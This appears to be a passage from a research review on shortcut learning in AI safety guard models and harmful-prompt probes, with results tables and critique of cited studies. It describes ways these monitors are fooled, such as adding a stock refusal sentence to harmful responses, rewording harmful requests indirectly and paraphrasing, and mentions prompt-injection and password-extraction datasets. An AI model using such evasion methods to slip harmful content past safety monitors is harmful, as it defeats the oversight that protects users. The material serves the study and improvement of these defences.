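Counterfactual inference tries to remove a shortcut after training, without changing the guard's weights. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the keywords, and passed the result through WildGuard. They then subtracted part of this score from the original score:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

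Here f is the guard's score before it is converted to a probability, λ depends on the share of keywords, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a guard flags every prompt with a score above zero. A harmless request scores 0.8, and its shuffled version scores 1.5. With λ = 0.6 and α = 1, the corrected score is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the guard no longer flags the request. But a harmful request that scores 0.7, and whose shuffled version also scores 1.5, has a corrected score of −0.2, so the guard doesn't flag it either.

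The experiment showed the same trade-off. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best setting raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 79.6 to 80.8.

Subtracting the keyword effect was not enough because the guards had also relied on keywords for many correct decisions, and subtraction gave them no other way to make those decisions. Shuffling is also a crude way to isolate a shortcut, since a shuffled request for bomb-making instructions still contains the word "bomb". Tasawong and colleagues therefore recommend more diverse training data and training methods that help guards learn the intent of a request.

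### Labels that change when a response is reworded

Paraphrasing is a more natural test than a list of keywords. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and then checked whether six guards kept the same label. Each guard gave every response a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. A response flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of the threshold. The table gives the percentage of responses that flipped, grouped by the original response's score.

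| Guard | Unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many responses are in each group. The percentages for the unsafe group are consistent with very small groups, such as 5 of 14 responses for the smaller Granite model and 17 of 32 for the smaller ShieldGemma. Multiples of these counts would fit too, but if 5 of 14 is correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. The safe group must be far larger, because a rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 responses. Most responses therefore probably scored as safe, and paraphrasing rarely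 changed their label.

The paper's average flip rates are also easy to misread because they weight the three groups equally, whatever their size. For the larger Granite model, the average is 27.9%, but only about 4% of all its responses had a flip if the smallest counts that fit its percentages are correct. Some flips may also be corrections. When most responses are harmless, one scored as unsafe may be a false alarm, in which case a paraphrase scored as safe gets the right label.

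The paraphrases are another source of uncertainty because the model that wrote them, Qwen 1.5 4B, also judged whether they kept the original meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. One paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is milder, so some change in the score is reasonable.

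A smaller test avoided this problem by using refusals that people had written and checked. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every wording an average safety score of at least 0.95 across the prompts. For some prompts, however, the score differed by more than 0.9 between two refusals with the same meaning. The high averages suggest that such large errors were rare.

### Training a guard on its own paraphrases

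Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Their method is self-supervised, so it needs no new human labels. It computes one target from the guard's own scores for a set of paraphrases, then penalises each score's distance from that target.

The choice of target affects the guard's accuracy. Suppose four paraphrases have safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. Training on their mean, 0.34, would raise three of the four scores because of one outlier. Pinneri and Louizos use the 25th percentile when a few scores are unusually high, which gives a target of about 0.14 here. They use the 75th percentile when a few scores are unusually low and the 40th when the scores are roughly symmetric. Training on the mean made the guards more consistent partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and it lowered their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark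 with human safety labels.

With the new target, the average flip rate across the six guards fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. But Pinneri and Louizos's test of temperature scaling shows that the flip rate is a poor measure of the improvement. Temperature scaling divides a guard's scores by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. It can't move a probability across the 0.5 threshold, so it changes no labels. Yet it lowered the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1% by moving responses from one group to another.

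Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this effect. After training, the flip rate fell for all six guards among responses that originally scored as unsafe, but it rose for five of the six among those that scored as safe, for example from 0.5% to 1.6% for the larger Llama Guard. Training also changed how many responses scored as unsafe. For the smaller Llama Guard, the smallest counts that fit the flip rates are 31 flips among 39 responses before training and 32 among 87 afterwards, so the number of flips may not have fallen. The accuracy gain in five of the six guards is better evidence that the training helped, because it doesn't depend on these groups.

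### Requests that state their aim less openly

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) studied the wording of requests instead of responses. Karne prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests. Language models checked that all three versions had the same intent, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample. Karne kept each guard's threshold at the value that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

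| Guard | Indirect requests flagged (%) | Blunt requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 76 |

The main model, Gemma 4 31B, was also sensitive to wording. It answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones, so the guards were weakest when the model was most likely to answer. Because indirect requests might simply be less harmful, Karne had the answers judged against the original request. Two automatic graders found harmful answers for 86% of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded indirectly.

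Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing the request's text, by computing the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests. Karne added this difference while the guard processed indirect requests that the main model had answered, and the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference computed the same way from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while a random change of equal size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

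### Refusals in the training data

Guard models that check responses can learn a different shortcut, treating a refusal as a sign that the response is harmless. To train these models, developers need both harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts. They often take the harmless ones from safety-trained models, which usually refuse such prompts, and the harmful ones from models without safety training, so refusals become associated with harmless responses. The shortcut can fail because a response can contain a refusal and still give harmful instructions.

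Feng and colleagues checked how often refusals are labelled harmless in two training datasets. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. GR-Train, the training data for a guard called GuardReasoner, contains 19,750 refusals, 114 of them labelled harmful. A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right for 89% of the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. A guard could thus get most of these labels right without looking at the harmful content.

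To find out whether guards use this cue, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to harmful responses and changed nothing else, so the correct label was still harmful. As a placebo, they added sentences with no refusal, including one about safety in general and one stating an unrelated fact. They tried three sentences of each kind and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's label from harmful to harmless. The table gives the percentage of failures among the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

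| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentence | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | not public | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | not public | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | not public | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | not public | 6.0 | 3.9 |
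| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard originally caught only 67% of these responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. The control sentences reversed almost none, which rules out the possibility that WildGuard was reacting to any added text. More complete refusals had a larger effect. A fragment of one stock sentence changed 4.6% of the labels and the full sentence changed 21.4%, while a fragment that expressed no refusal changed none. So WildGuard appears to respond to the meaning of a refusal and not just to individual words.

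The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Nvidia's Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. A plain refusal is therefore only one of several kinds of harmless response in the data.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. When Feng and colleagues averaged the results over two datasets and several ways of adding the sentence, the smaller model's failure rate was higher by 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. A larger model may be better able to process the rest of the response as well as the added sentence, although the experiment doesn't test this.

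Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. If the harm label had changed only because the guards misclassified the edited responses as refusals, the refusal label should usually have changed too. It changed in only 19% to 66% of the cases in which the harm label changed. The refusal sentence can therefore change the harm label even when the guard still labels the response as complying with the request.

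These tests don't show how often the failure occurs in deployment. Refusals that contain harmful content make up only 0.26% of the GR-Train responses to harmful prompts, but training data is a poor guide to what a deployed model writes.

### Switching off a few components

Sparse complementary masking tries to remove the refusal shortcut without changing the guard's weights. Feng and colleagues gave each attention head and each neuron in the guard a gate that is either open or closed, and trained only the gates. Attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons process it at each token.

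Training compares two versions of the guard. The retained version uses the components with open gates, and the complementary version uses only the others. If M is the list of gates, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, training minimises

L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

The first term trains the retained version to reproduce the original guard's normal outputs. The second trains the complementary version to reproduce the wrong outputs that the refusal sentences cause. The third penalises the number of closed gates, which keeps the complementary version small. For most guards, Feng and colleagues used 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had changed the label and 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals. After training, they permanently switched off the components with closed gates, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

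The method reduced the mean failure rate of the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 data from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The two GuardReasoner models improved least and still failed on 11.7% and 8.5% of the responses. On BeaverTails, which was not used in training, the mean rate fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, with F1 scores changing by at most 2.1 points.

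The guards' overall F1 for harmful responses also stayed almost the same, but their errors changed. For Llama Guard 3 8B, recall on unedited responses rose from 62.4% to 77.3%. Together with its F1 scores, this implies that its false alarms rose from 37 to 90 among 1,406 harmless responses. The masked guard had become stricter in general, which would make any inserted sentence less likely to change its label. For Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms rose only from 69 to 72, so greater strictness can't explain its improvement.

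In WildGuard, getting a good result required masking both attention heads and neurons. Masking only attention heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Masking only neurons reduced the failure rate to zero but lowered the guard's F1 from 75.9 to 41.6.

### Did the training data cause the refusal shortcut?

The insertion test shows that WildGuard uses refusals as a cue, and the masking experiment shows that a limited set of components accounts for much of the effect. Neither experiment shows where the shortcut came from, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any guard on different data. They infer a link to the training data from how the guards ranked by vulnerability, which they describe as consistent with their explanation. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were among the most vulnerable, and the Aegis2 guards were the least vulnerable.

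However, the guards differ in more than their refusals. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard builds on the language model Mistral 7B, while *Opir* (2026) lists the Aegis2 project's 8B guard as a Llama 3.1 model. Their training datasets also differ in many other respects. The order isn't perfect either, since Llama Guard 3 1B, whose training data is not public, failed more often than GuardReasoner 8B.

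General-purpose language models can show a similar bias without being trained as guards. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 such models which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except for a stock refusal added to one, so the correct answer was a tie. Nine models favoured the version with the refusal, GPT-4 Turbo by a net 97%. The effect was much weaker when the two responses came from different models, shifting results by at most 15 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. A guard could therefore inherit some of this bias from the language model it is built on.

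Karne's retraining experiments provide the kind of causal evidence that is missing for refusals. Karne fine-tuned the same guard, Qwen3Guard, on different sets of examples. Training on harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary harmless prompts, raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts containing words such as "kill" from 0.4% to 13.7%. When Karne trained the guard on indirect, direct and blunt forms of the harmful requests but left the harmless prompts in their usual wording, it flagged 16.1% of indirect harmless prompts, up from 0.6% before training. When the harmless prompts also appeared in all three forms, this rate fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the main model answered.

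Adding safe examples that resemble harmful ones could create the opposite shortcut. When Karne trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording plus 1,350 such safe prompts from OR-Bench, the share of indirect harmful requests it caught fell from 42% to 4%, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording as safe. These experiments show that a style found under only one label can become a shortcut, which makes Feng and colleagues' explanation plausible. A direct test would retrain WildGuard with correctly labeled harmful responses that contain refusals, keeping the base model and the rest of the data the same.

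Even if Aegis2's more varied responses protect against the refusal shortcut, they don't protect against others. NemoGuard, which was also trained on Aegis2, accepted 135 harmful requests in Tasawong and colleagues' keyword test, compared with 20 for WildGuard.

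## Harmful-prompt probes that respond to phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested activation probes that detect harmful prompts and concluded that they mostly respond to phrasing and trigger words. These probes take their input from a language model that has already processed the whole prompt, so they might have picked up what the model computed about the prompt's meaning and avoided the keyword bias seen in guard models. The failures were large, but it is less clear whether probing itself or the training examples caused them. Later experiments suggest it was mostly the examples.

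### Near-perfect accuracy that does not carry over

Wang and colleagues recorded the last token's final-layer activations in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on these activations. This type of classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 from each. In-distribution accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

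For the out-of-distribution test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test prompts came from Dolly (harmless) and from HarmBench and AdvBench (both harmful). The table shows the range across the seven models, in per cent.

| Harmful training prompts | In-distribution accuracy | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
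|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 12.4–20.8 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 4.8–11.0 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models caught fewer harmful prompts than probes on the smaller ones.

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results. If a probe reliably scored harmful prompts above harmless ones, it would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts as of the harmless ones at any threshold. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The Gemma 3 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly's prompts and none of HarmBench's.

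The phrasing of the datasets may be the reason. Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, and Dolly contains both. A probe that had partly learned to treat questions as harmful would produce this pattern, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their probes had done this.

### A word counter that does almost as well

Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that has no access to the language model. It counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and in the harmless training prompts, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new prompt as if they were independent:

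log odds of harm = log( P(harmful) / P(harmless) ) + Σ log( P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless) )

The sum runs over the words w in the prompt. Suppose the two classes are equally common, "how" is twice as frequent in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, "bomb" is 50 times as frequent, and the other words are equally frequent in both. The odds that "How to make a bomb" is harmful are then 2 × 50, or 100 to 1. The classifier can also count sequences of two or three words, which captures some of the phrasing.

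The naive Bayes classifier's in-distribution accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most dataset combinations. High accuracy from a surface baseline is evidence about the datasets, not about the cues the probes use. Two classifiers that are each right on 99% of the examples must agree on at least 98% of them, whatever features they use. Wang and colleagues reported naive Bayes results only in-distribution, where both naive Bayes and the probes are close to the maximum accuracy.

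A more informative comparison uses prompts on which word counts fail. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) made this comparison for a speaker's communicative intent. On phrasings held out of training, a word-count classifier had an accuracy of 0.48, about chance, while an activation probe reached at least 0.98 in the later layers. The task isn't harm detection, but the result shows that a probe can use information that word counts don't capture.

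Wang and colleagues' own comparison of layers provides better evidence. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, still had an in-distribution accuracy of 94% to 98%, so doing well on this test doesn't require an understanding of the prompt.

Llorente-Saguer (2026) found in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that final punctuation alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed it before fitting any probe. Wang and colleagues describe no such step, and their probe reads the last token, where a final punctuation mark would be.

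### Harmless content in the form of a harmful request

The cleaning test checks more directly what the probes use. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in each malicious prompt with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran the cleaned prompts through probes trained on the original harmful prompts and on harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly.

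The cleaned prompts are harmless, but the probes labeled 63% to 92% of them malicious, an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. Wang and colleagues partly obscure this result. One caption describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as high, which makes sense only if "malicious" counts as the right answer. They also write that a probe that detected harm should do much worse on cleaned prompts, but such a probe should correctly label nearly all of them harmless.

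Next, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that probes trained with Alpaca classified as malicious.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
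| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The content is harmless in both columns, so the drop must come from the wording. This is good evidence that the probes rely heavily on the form of a request. They don't rely on it completely, since removing the harmful content changed the label of 8% to 37% of the prompts.

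The higher accuracy after rewording doesn't mean the probes had become better at recognising harm, because a probe that labels every unfamiliar sentence harmless would score 100% on these prompts. The out-of-distribution results suggest that many of the probes tend to do this. Rewording the original harmful prompts would have shown whether the probes still detected them, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

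The experiment also lacks a control for strange wording. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", which can produce strange sentences. Applying the same kind of replacement to Alpaca prompts would have shown whether strange wording alone makes a probe more likely to flag a sentence. It could explain some of the effect, though probably not all of it.

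### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (2023) is a set of prompts for finding chat models that refuse safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?". The paper attributes the refusals it found to models being too sensitive to certain words.

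Wang and colleagues ran their probes on only the safe prompts and found false positive rates of 40% to 80%. They attribute these to trigger words, but the safe question about Python has the same sentence form as the unsafe one about a person, so a probe that reacts to form could also flag it. Separating the two explanations would require matching questions without the trigger word, such as "How can I stop a Python process?".

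### Is the fault in the examples or in the model's representation?

Wang and colleagues think probes inherently learn superficial patterns. They repeated parts of the study with logistic regression, a small neural network, other layers and models without chat training, and the failures remained. But every variant used the same kind of training data, which had no harmless prompts written to match the form of the harmful ones. Form and harm therefore predicted the labels about equally well, and changing the classifier does not separate the two.

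Other results in the paper suggest the models do represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. They didn't ask about the cleaned prompts, though, so the models' own answers might also depend partly on phrasing.

Their activation plots are weak evidence that models lack a representation of harm. Cleaned and malicious prompts appear close together, but the plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, and a direction with little variation can still separate the classes. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, the direction of greatest variation among harmless prompts had an AUROC of only 0.665 as a harm detector, while a direction fitted to the labels reached 0.982.

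Llorente-Saguer fitted that direction to AdvBench and Alpaca, without matched harmless prompts, and it still generalised well. It separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with an average AUROC of about 0.96, and from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of about 0.98. These results would be hard to explain if probes generally failed on new data. But the harmful prompts in the XSTest comparison came from other collections and are mostly instructions, whereas the XSTest prompts are mostly questions, so phrasing could have helped the probe here as well.

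Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoided this problem by using both the safe and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested each probe on an unseen type of prompt and its matching contrasts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore contain information about harm beyond the prompt's vocabulary, and a probe can learn to use some of it from a few hundred suitable examples.

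The advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench, a collection by different authors. There the probes had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing for false positives only on ordinary traffic would have missed most of this problem.

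*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) may help explain why changing layers didn't help Wang and colleagues. In the two models it examined, probes separated harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones best in the early to middle layers, and from similar-looking harmless ones best in much later layers. A probe trained only to separate harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones doesn't need the information that appears in later layers.

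### Changing only the training examples

To test whether the examples cause the problem, researchers need to change them and keep the classifier the same. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this for a related task, using probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in the conversation, so position and text length alone distinguish them from the attacks with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

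Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to match each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the attack. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting would no longer identify an attack. The table gives median percentages across six models for applications included in the probes' training data.

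| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions to people flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59 | 95 | 81 | 91 |
| With matched examples | 17 | 11 | 33 | 95 |

The classifier was the same in both rows, so the examples caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, each addition mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced the share of look-alikes flagged to 12% but left false alarms on twins at 37%.

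In applications the probes had not seen, false alarms on twins fell from 39% to 6%. But at the default threshold, the probes caught 58% of attacks that had no special formatting, down from 89%. As with Karne's retraining of a guard model, better-matched examples can remove a shortcut without making the classifier reliable everywhere.

A probe's design can also make it respond to trigger words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that score every token for signs of requests for biological or chemical weapons in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Keywords still triggered false alarms even though earlier work had already added a good deal of harmless biology and chemistry text to the training data. He and colleagues attribute this to how the probes combine token scores, which lets a few high-scoring words decide the result. Their alternative averages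 the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows.

They tested it on 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and typo corrections, that contained one of 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Its AUROC was 1.5 points higher than the earlier method's on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3. All the probes, and a language model fine-tuned for the task, still did worse on this test than on the ordinary biology tests. Because the windows overlap, a single very high-scoring token can still raise all eight.

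A probe may also miss information because of where it reads the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify the input, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on datasets withheld from training by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain is therefore not evidence that the probe had started to detect harmfulness, and David and Fomin don't claim that it had.

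### Pairs that share their words but differ in intent

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes probes for malicious intent as sophisticated keyword counters. Removing the most predictive words (lexical ablation) reduced the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that the ranking has almost reversed, whereas a probe that had only lost its one cue would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The reversal could happen if, for example, the ablation removed alarming words from the harmful prompts but left milder ones in the harmless prompts. The result is strong evidence that the probes depend on the removed words, but weaker evidence of a shortcut, because deleting "bomb" from a request for bomb-making instructions also deletes much of what made it harmful.

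A comparison between prompts with the same vocabulary avoids this difficulty, and *The Illusion of Intent* reports that standard probes have weaknesses there too. Its proposed remedy is Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. One common way to train on pairs is to minimise

loss = −log σ( z_harmful − z_harmless )

where z is the probe's score for each prompt and σ is the function that converts a score into a probability. If the word "kill" adds 2 to both scores, the difference stays the same and the word does nothing to reduce the loss. The probe can reduce it only by using something that differs within the pair. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because a language model's activations for a word depend on the words before it.

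In a preliminary pilot study, Contrastive Intent Probing was substantially more robust than standard probes on pairs of prompts that share the same vocabulary. It trains on similar pairs, so the gain may not extend to other prompts. Tsatsos's probes also trained on contrasting prompts that shared alarming words, and their advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench than on XSTest.

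## Malicious-prompt classifiers that recognise the source dataset

A probe trained on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts can score well by learning how each collection phrases its prompts. Training on many collections should make this harder, but a probe can still do well on a pool of 18 public datasets by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, combined the datasets into this pool of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret.

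For most tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Mosscap, for example, consists of about 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, all with the same system prompt, which names the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that reacts to this system prompt can label all of Mosscap correctly without using anything the user wrote.

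Given the sizes and label proportions of the datasets, a program that knew only each prompt's source and always chose the more common label in that dataset would be right about 90% of the time. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that prompt's dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97. Fomin's probes do better than this on new prompts from the same datasets, so they must also use other information. In the jayavibhav dataset, for instance, half the prompts are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help, yet a probe classified 94.5% of the test prompts correctly.

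### How recognisable a dataset is

The test of whether a classifier can identify an example's source dataset comes from computer vision. In 2011, Torralba and Efros showed that classifiers could identify fairly reliably which dataset a photograph came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test with three much larger and more varied image collections, and a network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new images.

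*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports that a neural network can often identify which dataset a text came from. On three datasets built from the same web crawl with similar filters, the network was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On two of them, it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% and guessing gives 50%. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting lowered the network's accuracy from 87% to 72%, so formatting explained only part of its success.

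Malicious-prompt datasets differ from one another far more than three versions of the same web crawl do. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. This SAE has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on an average token. The classifier identified the correct dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of the prompts, compared with 89.1% for a similar classifier that used the final layer's raw activations. The source is therefore easy to identify from the probes' inputs, but this doesn't show that the probes use it.

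### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the pool into five random parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Each dataset contributes to both the training and the test data, so recognising the source helps a classifier in both. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers withhold one dataset from training, test on it, and repeat for every dataset. Fomin adapted the method from research on domain generalisation, which tries to train classifiers that work on unfamiliar kinds of data.

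| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models score almost equally well in cross-validation, but their scores fall by very different amounts on held-out datasets. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin used the layer that did best on the held-out datasets, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. The gaps could also be overstated, because each held-out AUROC pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If those scores are on different scales, the pooled figure can be low even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well.

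Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a separate comparison for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
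| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The largest gap is on jayavibhav, which contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts. Source recognition can't explain this gap, because it doesn't help classify prompts within a balanced dataset. The probe probably learned patterns that separate malicious from harmless prompts in jayavibhav but not in other datasets.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But changing the threshold can't fix a poor ranking, such as the held-out AUROC of 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

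High accuracy on a held-out dataset can also mislead when the dataset has only one label. InjecAgent contains conversations in which an AI agent calls a tool and the tool's reply includes an attacker's instruction. With InjecAgent held out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 98.9% of these conversations. The probe on Qwen3.5 2B flagged none, and probes on two layers of Llama 3.3 70B flagged 29% and 65%. None of the harmless datasets consists of tool conversations, so the Llama 3.1 8B probe may be detecting the attacks or flagging anything in this unfamiliar format.

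Holding out one dataset is also a weaker test when another in the pool resembles it. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. When Fomin held out one at a time, the probes classified 71.1% of the two datasets' prompts correctly. Holding out both lowered accuracy to 44.6%. An audit of the pool also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all between datasets with only harmless prompts.

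### A score for features that depend on one dataset

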